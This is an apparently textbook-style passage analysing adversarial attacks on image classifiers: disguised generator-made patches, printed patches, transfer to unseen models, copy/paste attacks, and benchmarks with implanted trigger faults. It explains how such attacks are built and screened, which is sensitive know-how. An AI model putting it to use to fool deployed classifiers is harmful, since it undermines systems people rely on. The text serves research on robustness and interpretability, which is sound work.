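Some disguises were less successful. One patch for the target class "pufferfish" plainly shows a crane, and the network classified it as a crane when the patch filled the whole image. But Casper and colleagues noticed that the crane's colours and markings also resembled a pufferfish's. Shrinking the patch may obscure the crane's distinguishing details and make the pufferfish markings more prominent, so the attack may work partly because the patch is small.

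The team accepts that a patch is not disguised, and arguably not adversarial, to the extent that it resembles the target class. They reply that the disguise was generally much more prominent than the resemblance, and that people find pufferfish markings more easily once they know what to look for. The second point is reasonable, but the team relied on its own impression. It could be tested by showing the patches to people who don't know the target class and asking what they see.

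### Seven versions compared

Casper and colleagues made patches in seven ways to find out which parts of the method mattered. Every version kept the random transformations and the penalty on total variation.

| Version | Generator | Realism term ($D$) | One-class term ($H$) | Not-the-target term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No generator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
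| No realism term | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No one-class term | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No not-the-target term | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generator only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pixel-level baseline | No | No | No | No |

The pixel-level baseline is the original adversarial patch method, which Brown and colleagues published in 2017. All seven versions started from one of the generator's images, so even the baseline's patches could initially look like an object.

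For each version, the team chose target classes at random and kept making universal patches until it had 250 disguised ones. A patch counted as disguised if ResNet50, given only the patch, didn't label it as the target class. The team then inserted each patch into 100 source images and averaged the classifier's confidence in the target class.

The pixel-level baseline was the least effective of the seven versions at attacking the network and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. So in this test, using the generator and the extra terms to produce a describable feature didn't weaken the attack. Among the other versions, some gave better disguises and others stronger attacks, and an attacker can shift the balance by changing the weights. Results varied widely within each version, largely because some target classes were easier to reach.

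Natural pictures of the target class fooled the classifier far less than any of these patches. When the team resized such pictures and pasted them into the same kinds of images, the mean confidence in the target class was only 0.0024. Confidence spread evenly over a thousand classes would be 0.001 each. Squares cut from the middle of target-class pictures did no better, at 0.0018. A small generated picture of something else can therefore make the classifier answer "fly", even though a small picture of a real fly hardly affects its answer.

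The comparison is weaker evidence of how the patches look to people. The test for disguise only excludes patches that ResNet50 gives the target label, so a meaningless blur would pass. The team also used the confidence with which Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, assigned each patch to a class as a substitute for human judgements of realism. The full method and the version without the realism term did best on this measure. In an earlier round, reported in the draft, leaving out the realism term gave more convincing disguises by the same measure but weaker attacks.

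A classifier is an unreliable test of realism, since AlexNet labelled Zhou and Firestone's meaningless patterns as familiar objects. Casper and colleagues say in the draft that their disguised patches often looked unnatural in the way generated pictures do, and that a person might find them suspicious. The patches may be good enough for suggesting a model's weaknesses, but less useful to an attacker who has to avoid attention.

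### Printed patches

For the physical test, the team made 100 new patches with the full method and 100 with the pixel-level baseline, then printed the ten from each that had the highest mean confidence in the digital test. The team photographed each printed patch beside nine household objects that ImageNet includes, such as a banana, a backpack and a toaster. ResNet50 had labelled every object correctly without a patch.

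For the generator's patches, the mean confidence in the target class over the 90 photographs was 0.312, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The mean is not the success rate, because the target class is always the top label when its confidence is above 0.5 and can also be the top label with less. In one successful photograph, the classifier labelled a banana beside a patch "schipperke", a breed of dog, with 98% confidence.

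The pixel-level baseline did better here, although it was the weakest version in the digital comparison. The draft gives its mean confidence as 0.474 (standard deviation 0.423). Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may be less reliable than the baseline's in the real world, but consider the overall level of success comparable.

They ran no significance test, because each patch appears in nine photographs and the results are therefore not independent. If all 90 results for each method were independent, the gap of 0.162 would be roughly three standard errors, or slightly less, which is strong evidence for the baseline. If every patch did equally well beside all nine objects, each method would effectively have only ten results, and the gap would be about one standard error. The true figure is probably between these extremes, so there is some evidence that the pixel patches were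 stronger in print, but it is not conclusive.

The selection of patches may explain the reversal. The digital comparison covered 250 disguised patches per version, while the physical test used the best ten of 100. A method with uneven results can have a poor average but an excellent top ten. Because of this selection, 0.312 describes only the best tenth of the generator's patches, and a patch chosen at random would probably do worse. On the page that accompanies their code, Casper and colleagues advise running several trials because success varies.

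The physical test shows that some describable features survive printing and photography, but not that making an attack describable makes it more effective in the physical world.

### Other classifiers and retraining

All the attacks so far required ResNet50's parameters. To test transfer, Casper and colleagues made patches and generalised patches by attacking a group of other networks at once, then tried them on ResNet50. The group included AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3 and a vision transformer, which has a rather different design.

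Many of the attacks failed, but a "sizable fraction" gave the target class a mean confidence above 0.1. The paper shows the best five of 64 for each type of patch. A confidence of 0.1 is a hundred times what each class would get if confidence were spread evenly over a thousand classes, so the patches had some effect on a network whose parameters weren't used to make them. However, a class with a confidence of 0.1 will often not be the top label.

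The test was also fairly favourable to the attacker, because the group included the two adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, which have the same design as the network under attack but different parameters. An attacker who knew nothing about a company's classifier could not count on having networks so similar to it. The attacker can, however, make many patches and keep only those that work, if the company allows enough attempts.

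The team also tested whether adversarial training could help. It chose five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger or frying pan and wok. For each pair it prepared sets of 1,024 images, half from each class and half with an attack, so the network couldn't learn to give one label whenever a patch appeared. The team then trained the network to choose between the two classes, separately for patch, region and channel attacks.

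Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average. The average gain was 60 points for patches, 33 for channel attacks and 32 for region attacks. Averages for individual pairs ranged from 34 points for alligators and crocodiles to 49 for scuba divers and snorkels.

The published table omits the accuracies before training, which makes these gains hard to interpret. The largest gain, 69 points for patches on scuba divers and snorkels, is possible only if the network began at 31% or lower. That would be low for a set in which half the images had no attack, because a network normally gets most of those right, so the figures may cover only the attacked images.

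Casper and colleagues prepared their attacked images before retraining the network, whereas Mądry and colleagues attacked every batch afresh during training. They report no new attack on the retrained network. Their result shows that a network can learn to handle a known set of features when choosing between only two classes, but an attacker who starts again with the retrained network might find different features. They also note in the draft that feature-level attacks take longer to make, which could limit their use in adversarial training.

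### From coloured circles to a traffic light

To show that the attacks also help people understand a network, Casper and colleagues used them to predict its mistakes on combinations of natural pictures.

In the main example, the goal is to make ResNet50 classify photographs of bees as flies. A pixel-level patch made for this contains fine patterns and no coherent objects, while a patch made with the generator contains coloured circles. A person who sees the second patch might guess that coloured circles make ResNet50 more likely to mistake a bee for a fly.

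The guess may be wrong even if the patch works perfectly, because a generated picture can affect a network through fine patterns that people overlook, while the circles have no effect. Casper, Li and colleagues later point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that, without further tests, nobody can tell whether a network responds to the part of the picture that people recognise. The problem is more pressing because natural pictures of the target class failed in the earlier comparison, which shows that the patches contain something ordinary pictures of the target lack.

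A copy/paste attack is a way to test the guess:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, here "bee" and "fly".
2. Make features that push many different bee photographs towards "fly". Leave out the disguise terms, because the aim is now to learn about the network.
3. Look through the results for something that resembles a natural object. Coloured circles suggest a traffic light.
4. Paste an ordinary picture of that object into a photograph of a bee, and give the result to the classifier.

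Pasting a traffic light into one photograph changed ResNet50's prediction from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence. Its confidence in "fly" was at most 45% before that, so the odds in favour of "fly" rose by a factor of at least 39, from at most 0.8 to 1 to about 32 to 1.

This is a better test than asking whether an interpretation sounds plausible, because a prediction about a traffic light can turn out to be wrong. People can find a reason for almost any pattern, and might say that coloured circles remind them of an insect's eyes. The test also avoids the problem of hidden patterns, because nobody adjusted the picture of the traffic light to affect ResNet50. If the label still changes, the cause must be either something the traffic light naturally contains or the pasting itself.

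The result doesn't prove that the circles are responsible, because a traffic light also has a dark, upright casing and covers part of the photograph. Pasting in the same traffic light with its lamps painted black would help separate these explanations. It would also help to know how many objects a person tried before finding one that worked, since a single success after many failures is weaker evidence.

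The draft reports averages for this pair of classes and two others:

| Source and target | Pasted feature | Mean target confidence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee to fly | Traffic light | 29.8% | 86.6% |
| Indian elephant to African elephant | Something blue | 43.7% | 72.6% |
| Pufferfish to lionfish | Butterfly wings | 2.0% | 46.5% |

Each average covers only the six of the source class's 50 test photographs on which the pasted feature produced the highest confidence in the target. The average confidence in "fly" across all 50 bee photographs could be anywhere from 10.4%, if the other 44 had a confidence of zero, to the published 86.6%, if they all did as well as the best six.

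Selecting the highest final values also favours photographs that were already difficult for the network. Its confidence in "fly" was nearly 30% before a traffic light was added, and its confidence in "African elephant" was nearly 44% before something blue was added. This objection applies less to the pufferfish example, where the starting confidence was only 2%.

Casper and colleagues say that copy/paste attacks worked most clearly when the two classes were related. Their method has an advantage in such cases. Other researchers had designed copy/paste attacks by studying which features a network associates with a class, but a feature typical of flies may also be typical of bees. Suppose that wings add 3 to the scores for both "fly" and "bee". Adding wings to a picture of a bee then leaves the difference between the scores unchanged. If a coloured circle adds 1 to "fly" and subtracts 1 from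 "bee", it raises "fly" by 2 relative to "bee", and a search that starts from photographs of bees will find it.

To check this, the team also generated pictures, without a source photograph, that maximized the network's output for a single class. The "fly" pictures showed only limited signs of anything like a traffic light, and the "African elephant" pictures were no bluer than the "Indian elephant" ones. Anyone relying on these pictures would probably have missed both weaknesses. However, the researchers compared the pictures by eye and already knew which features to look for.

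Feature-level attacks also revealed some simpler associations. Patches for "barbershop" contained the stripes of a barber's pole, and patches for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, though only the stripes are a sensible cue. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods for visualising what a network responds to could have found these associations too.

### The claim of unique versatility

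Casper and colleagues call their attacks "uniquely versatile" and support this with a table that compares them with more than 30 earlier methods on seven abilities. In the table, only their method is credited with all seven: its attacks can be targeted, universal, disguised, physically realisable and black-box, they help to design copy/paste attacks, and they work on ImageNet.

The team chose the columns and awarded the ticks itself, and warns that two methods with the same tick may not perform equally well. The tick for black-box attacks, for example, is based on the transfer test in which many attempts failed. Some entries are also questionable. The original adversarial patch has a cross under "disguised", although, according to the draft, Brown and colleagues had made disguised patches by the same method as the pixel-level baseline.

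The ticks also come from separate experiments. The copy/paste tests left out the disguise terms, and the transfer test used different patches from the ones the team printed. According to the draft, adding requirements makes attacks less successful, and more of them have to be screened to find good ones. The table is therefore better evidence that the method can be adapted to many purposes than that a single attack can have all seven properties.

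### Limits addressed by later work

The later study, also with Casper as lead author, addresses two of these limits. It automates the choice of natural pictures to paste, and it tests interpretations on 1,000 people, who had to identify from generated pictures what triggered faults in a network. The researchers had implanted these faults themselves, so they could check the answers instead of relying on their own impressions. However, the test doesn't measure whether a disguised patch looks realistic or still resembles its target class.

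## What adversarial images reveal about a model

An attack proves that a model can fail. People often call attacks "interpretable" too, which can mean three different things. A change is describable if one person could reproduce it from another person's words. It is explanatory if the described feature caused the error on that image. It is predictive if the description helps people pick out new images on which the model will fail.

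Describability is easy to check by asking someone to make the change again. To check an explanation, a researcher has to remove the feature, leave everything else alone, and see whether the correct label comes back. Prediction needs new images and a comparison:

$$\Delta=P(\text{error}\mid\text{feature added})-P(\text{error}\mid\text{control added}).$$

The control is a similar change that leaves out the feature. If a model misreads 40 of 100 photographs with a traffic light pasted in and 35 of 100 with a plain grey box of the same size, the difference in error rate, $\Delta$, is only five percentage points, and most of the errors come from covering part of the picture.

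| Property | Panda with invisible static | Panda with a brown tint that fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| Describable | No | Yes |
| Explanatory | The static causes the error, but nobody can say which part of it matters | The tint causes the error, though the model may be reacting to brightness instead of colour |
| Predictive | A program can add similar static to other images, but a person learns nothing from looking at it | Only if brown pandas fool the model more often than, say, darker ones |

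The tinted panda does better in this table, but only describability comes with the method. The other two properties still need experiments.

### The case for pixel-level perturbations

A pixel-level attack can find any pattern that the network responds to, including patterns that people have no words for or wouldn't have thought to look for. A colour attack can only find weaknesses to changes in colour, and an attack that uses a generator is limited to images the generator can produce.

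Adversarial perturbations share structure across images, although each one looks random by itself. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of what attacks have taught researchers about deep networks, reports that the smallest successful changes to different images lie mostly within a limited set of shared directions. The survey presents this as a sign that classifiers rely on simple, brittle features of their training data.

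Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

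$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

Suppose a faint pattern's average agreement with the correct label is 0.4, and an attacker can shift it by 1 in either direction. Under attack, the average falls to −0.6, so the pattern now points to the wrong class. The pattern is useful on unaltered images but not robust to attack. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.

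### The relabelling experiment

If networks do rely on such patterns, an adversarial change should contain real information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on images that all look mislabelled:

1. Train a network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image. In one version the choice is random, so it occasionally lands on the true class. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every cat is assigned "deer".
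3. Alter the image with 100 gradient steps, staying within an L2 distance of 0.5, so that the network reports the target class. The image still looks like a cat.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

People would expect the new network to learn nothing useful. With the fixed targets, it should even learn to label cat shapes as deer, and so get every real cat wrong. The table gives its accuracy on the ordinary photographs. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%.

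| Network used to alter the images | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% |

The 43.7% is the more striking result, because everything a person can see in those training images would teach the new network the wrong label. The network gave that wrong label, such as "deer" for a cat, on only 16.2% of test images. When the changes to the training images came from an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, and the new network was correct on 5.8% of test images and gave the shifted label on 65.5%. An adversarially trained network relies less on brittle patterns, so changes made with it add fewer of those patterns to the images.

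The networks also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, so they had not just adapted to quirks of the usual test set. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% and 64.4%. Those figures are harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes that were grouped into the nine.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the brittle patterns. To make a picture labelled "cat", for example, they adjusted an unrelated training image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a particular cat. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way scored 85.4% on normal photographs. It kept 48.2% accuracy under attacks of L2 size 0.25, against 4.5% for a network trained on the original images, so changing the data had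 made ordinary training produce a partly robust network.

The experiments also suggest why adversarial examples often fool several networks. If separately trained networks learn the same brittle patterns, changing those patterns will affect them all. Consistent with this, the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

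### Replies to the experiment

The results have held up. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were sceptical at first, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment. Most of the disagreement has been about what the experiment means.

Goh examined whether the attack could add visible cues to the altered images. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that pushes a dog towards "aeroplane" might make the picture slightly bluer. With random targets, no other visible cue goes with the new label, so a network could learn from even a slight tint. Goh found that such cues contribute a little to the result for random targets, but found no evidence that they affect the result for fixed targets, where a network that relied on the visible content would learn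 the wrong labels.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing a new network can use. He altered each image to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, kept giving the correct label:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are the others, $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the correct one. With changes limited by L2 norm, these attacks fooled $f$ 99.3% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for attacks made with projected gradient descent. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, a new network trained on his images labelled just 2.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 33.2%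 for one trained on images made with projected gradient descent.

He also built a task with no brittle patterns. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer for nearly every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

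Two patches of static can look equally meaningless even though one contains a pattern shared by many networks and the other exploits an accident of one training run. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test them on other networks.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that some do, so fixing faults such as memorised labels will not remove the problem. When Nakkiran's replication used ordinary projected gradient descent to change each pixel by up to 8/255, however, the new network got 23.7% of photographs right and gave the shifted label for 40.4%. The network had learned more from the visible content than from the hidden patterns, the opposite of the original result. How much a network learns from the hidden patterns therefore depends on the attack.

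Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, until it labelled 63.1% of test images correctly, then used it to label the training images. He trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had mislabelled, leaving the images unaltered and keeping the wrong labels. The new network labelled 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes as digits, such as a dress as an "8". A second network, trained only on these pictures and labels, classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly.

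Wallace concludes that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is another example of this. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear on green, and a new network trained on that mistake will learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. But they point out that Nakkiran's labels also matched a trained network's predictions, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. For a new network to learn something useful, the images must therefore also contain patterns that help with real photographs.

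Later work is divided on how useful the patterns are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns help little when networks learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They call them "paradigm-wise shortcuts" because the patterns help mainly with one style of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the small patterns are usually entangled with larger ones that people can interpret. On that view, a unit in the network that responds to a dog's ear also responds to a fine texture that tends to occur with ears, and an attack adds the texture without the ear.

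The relabelling experiment shows that ordinary attacks often work by changing patterns that help to classify real images. It doesn't identify those patterns, and it can't explain why a network misclassified a particular cat image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the eyesight or the mental ability to grasp patterns spread finely across a whole image.

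Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails, for example, leaves out part of what the model uses. This would also limit what describable attacks can reveal about a model.

### Why robust models have meaningful gradients

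When researchers enlarge an ordinary network's gradient and display it as a picture, it looks like static. The gradient of an adversarially trained network often looks more like the object, with recognisable outlines. Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified problem, in which the images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and the classifier is linear.

Take images with only two pixels. The first averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both pixels are equally informative, because in each the average is one standard deviation from zero. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by the variance to get the weights:

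$$w_1=\frac{1}{1^2}=1,\qquad w_2=\frac{0.1}{0.1^2}=10 .$$

The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so here the gradient points almost entirely along the second pixel. A person comparing typical images from the two classes would see a difference almost entirely in the first pixel. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class averages is about 79 degrees.

Adversarial training makes the classifier act as though every pixel were noisier than it is. In their analysis, a variance of $s$ becomes

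$$s_r=\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}\,,$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the size of the attack. If $1/\lambda=0.25$, the variances 1 and 0.01 become 1.46 and 0.31. The weights are then about 0.69 and 0.33, and the angle shrinks to 20 degrees. The gradient now points roughly towards what a typical member of the other class looks like, which is why people find it meaningful.

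Their theorem covers only this simple setting and compares the worst cases for the two kinds of classifier, so it doesn't guarantee a clearer gradient every time. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a small convolutional network. It proves that, on artificial data with both robust and brittle features, the network mostly learns the brittle ones under ordinary training, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones and suppresses the brittle ones.

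A clear gradient makes a robust network easier to study, but it describes only that network. If a company uses an ordinary classifier, the gradient of an adversarially trained copy may show a dog's outline while the company's classifier relies on something else.

### Superposition

Neither of these accounts explains much about how a network stores the patterns it uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the way networks store patterns makes them vulnerable and is also why perturbations look like noise.

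A network layer with 20 numbers can keep 20 features fully separate by giving each its own direction. It can store more than 20 if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well when most features are absent from most images, because the few that are present rarely interfere with one another. The network can also learn to ignore weak signals, which are probably interference.

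An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap by 0.1 with the feature for "fur", and the network ignores any fur signal below 0.1. Raising one of the 50 by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the fur signal, which has no effect. Raising all of them adds

$$50\times 0.05\times 0.1=0.25,$$

and the network responds as though it had detected fur. The 50 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with fur, so the combined change to the image looks like noise. If this is right, a full description of the perturbation would be a long list of tiny, unrelated changes.

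Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models, which compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct all 100. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was present, from 10% of the time to always. Rarer features lead to more superposition, which they measured as the number of features stored per hidden unit. They then attacked each model with changes up to 10% the size of a typical input.

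Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where models stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the models examined closely, it roughly halved the interference between features. Some robust models were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

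Making features rarer also changes the test data, so the first comparison is less well controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since fewer active features leave an attacker less to exploit. The adversarially trained models are better evidence because each was compared with a model trained on equally rare features.

The true features of a real network are unknown, so they can't be counted. For ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a layer's values as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. This should be harder when a layer has more features packed together. They compared an ordinary network with three adversarially trained against attacks of increasing size. With the same number of dictionary entries allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer values of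 the more robust networks more accurately.

Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 entries on average, and an image attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. The one-step attack raised the average only to 128, so a network can apparently be attacked with little or no increase.

Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed, so they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition. They accept that there may be other causes, but they know of no other reason why robust networks should be easier to reconstruct. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes features occur together more regularly, which would let an autoencoder reproduce them with fewer entries even if they overlapped just as much.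 It is also unclear which network they used, because the layer sizes they list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of ResNet-50, while ResNet18's run from 64 to 512.

### The size of a class

In a different account, Salvatore and colleagues define a class's perceptual manifold as all the images to which a network gives that class a probability above 90%. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also any static that the network confidently labels "cat".

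To explore this region, they start from random noise, follow the gradient until the network is 90% sure of "cat", save the picture, and begin again with new noise. They then measure in how many directions the saved pictures vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, the participation ratio is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a value of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2 because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

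A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The region of images that an ordinary network assigned to each class had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class had about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by a measure based on distances between neighbouring pictures. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the region had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528. The same was true of CLIP, which matches images to text. Its region for a string of random letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

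If the region of images that a model labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost every image. In a simplified geometric model with 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance between two random images is 512. The average squared distance from a random image to the region is about 500 when the region has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. On this account, a photograph of a dog is easy to turn into a "cat" because part of the "cat" region is almost always nearby.

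If this account is right, more robust networks should have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the regions had fewer dimensions as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce them. More robust networks also had regions further from random images. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions per class, far more than real photographs have. Nearly all the saved pictures looked like noise, but a few from the smallest regions of the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

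The way the pictures were collected makes the figure of 3,060 dimensions less informative. Each picture started as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the saved picture is still almost entirely the original noise, and a collection of such pictures will have nearly 3,072 dimensions whatever the region's overall shape. For an ordinary network, the figure may therefore show little more than that an image the network confidently labels "cat" lies close to any noise image, which means the network is easy to fool.

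This can't account for the robust networks, whose saved pictures ended up far from the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances measured from real photographs closely track those measured from noise, but they did not report dimensions for searches that began from photographs. A correlation across 18 networks also can't show that a smaller region makes a network robust. The result could also be compatible with superposition, since interference between features would let many kinds of noise trigger the same class.

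Both accounts address why networks in general are so easy to fool, but they are of little help in predicting which photographs a particular classifier will misclassify.

### Semantic attacks as diagnostic tools

Tools built around describable features are meant to help answer that practical question. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what an ImageNet classifier responds to. They ran a million images through the network, recorded its internal values at one random position in each, and placed similar values near each other on a flat map. For each small area of the map, they averaged the values and generated a picture that would produce that average.

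A person can then compare the areas that favour two similar classes. Some of the areas that favoured "wok" over "frying pan" looked like noodles, and pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan could change the label to "wok". Less obviously, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale produced the label "great white shark". One possible reason is that the baseball's red stitching resembles a shark's mouth. The result doesn't test that explanation, but it does show that a description of the areas can predict how the model will label an altered image.

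Such maps, like the test with the bee and the traffic light, require a person to notice the right object. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates this step. The program generates patches that push the network's classification of images from one class towards another, searches a collection of natural images for ones that the network responds to similarly, pastes these into test photographs, and keeps the most effective ones. It reproduced earlier copy/paste attacks and found hundreds of other describable weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier without human help.

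Nobody has a full list of a real network's faults, so even hundreds of successes don't show how many weaknesses a method misses. For their 2023 benchmark, Casper, Li and colleagues therefore implanted known faults by training a network to give a chosen wrong label whenever one of 12 triggers appeared. The triggers were of three types: a small patch such as a smiley face, a texture applied to the whole picture, and a natural object such as a fork.

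They first tried 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. These often failed to pick out the trigger, even on images that contained it. They then tested methods that generate pictures from the network alone, and asked people to look at the pictures and choose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, they recognised it in about 42% of cases, since $0.42+0.58/8\approx0.49$. Feature-level attacks did best in the first round of tests, and the team then developed two new versions of them.

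A 2024 public competition used the same benchmark, and its four featured entries included a new record, but the organisers still considered it hard to help people find implanted faults reliably. Real faults may be even harder to find. Implanted triggers are designed to be strong, and the people looking for them have a list that includes the right answer. An engineer with a new classifier has no such list and doesn't know whether there is a fault to find.

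### Finding the real cause

Any tool of this kind can only reveal failures that its generator can produce, so it may miss serious weaknesses in the model. People may also see a familiar object in a pattern that affects the model for some other reason, as could have happened with the coloured circles and the traffic light. This is a realistic concern because generators learn from natural photographs, which the relabelling experiment showed contain brittle patterns as well as objects.

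Pasting in different versions of the picture can help to separate the object's effect from that of a hidden pattern. For a patch that seems to show noodles and makes a frying pan look like a wok to the model, a researcher could try the following:

| Picture pasted beside the frying pan | Result if noodles are the cause | Result if something else is |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of noodles from several unrelated sources | Many errors | Few errors |
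| The generated patch, blurred until only the noodle shapes remain | Many errors | Few errors if fine texture was responsible |
| The same noodles, cut into small tiles and shuffled | Fewer errors | As many errors if colour or fine texture is enough |
| A plain square of the noodles' average colour | Few errors | As many errors if colour or covering the pan is enough |

The photographs of noodles test whether the description predicts new errors, and the other three pictures help explain those errors. Researchers should write down their guess before the test, report every object they tried, and use photographs they didn't use in the search. If someone tries 20 objects that have no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

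Sparse autoencoders could provide a further check. If a generated patch works because it shows noodles, it should activate many of the same dictionary entries as a photograph of noodles. If it works by interference, it should also activate many unrelated entries, as Gorton and Lewis found with pixel-level attacks.

None of these checks can reveal a failure that the generator can't draw. To test for this problem, researchers could implant faults with triggers unlike anything in the generator's training images and count how many the tool finds. They should include some models without implanted faults to see how often people report one anyway. A pixel-level search also helps because it doesn't depend on the generator. If it easily finds patches that produce a certain label and the generator finds none, the model has a weakness that the generator misses.

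## Universal, physical and black-box attacks

An attacker who has a photograph, the model's parameters and a way to upload image files can fool almost any undefended classifier. Outside the laboratory, the attacker may lack one or more of these. If the change must be prepared before the photograph exists, the attacker can use a universal attack, which applies one change to many images. If the model takes its input from a camera, the attacker needs a physically realisable attack, which still works after someone has made it as an object and photographed it. If a company keeps the model's parameters secret, the attacker can use a black-box attack, which needs no parameters or gradients.

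Casper and colleagues described their generator-made attacks as universal, physical and black-box. Pixel-level attacks had already shown each of these properties by 2017, so an attack doesn't need describable content to have any of them. Such content might still make these attacks easier to disguise, more likely to work when photographed, or quicker to find.

### What each property adds to the search

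Each property takes away something the attacker knew, and the search has to make up for it.

| Property | What the attacker doesn't know | How the search changes |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Which image the model will receive | Average the loss over many images |
| Physically realisable | Distance, angle, light and camera | Average the loss over simulated viewing conditions |
| Black-box, by transfer | The model's parameters | Lower the loss on substitute models and hope that the error carries over |
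| Black-box, by queries | The model's parameters | Submit images and improve the change from the model's answers |

An attack with the first three features looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L\big(F_k(\tau(x+\delta)),\,t\big)\right],$$

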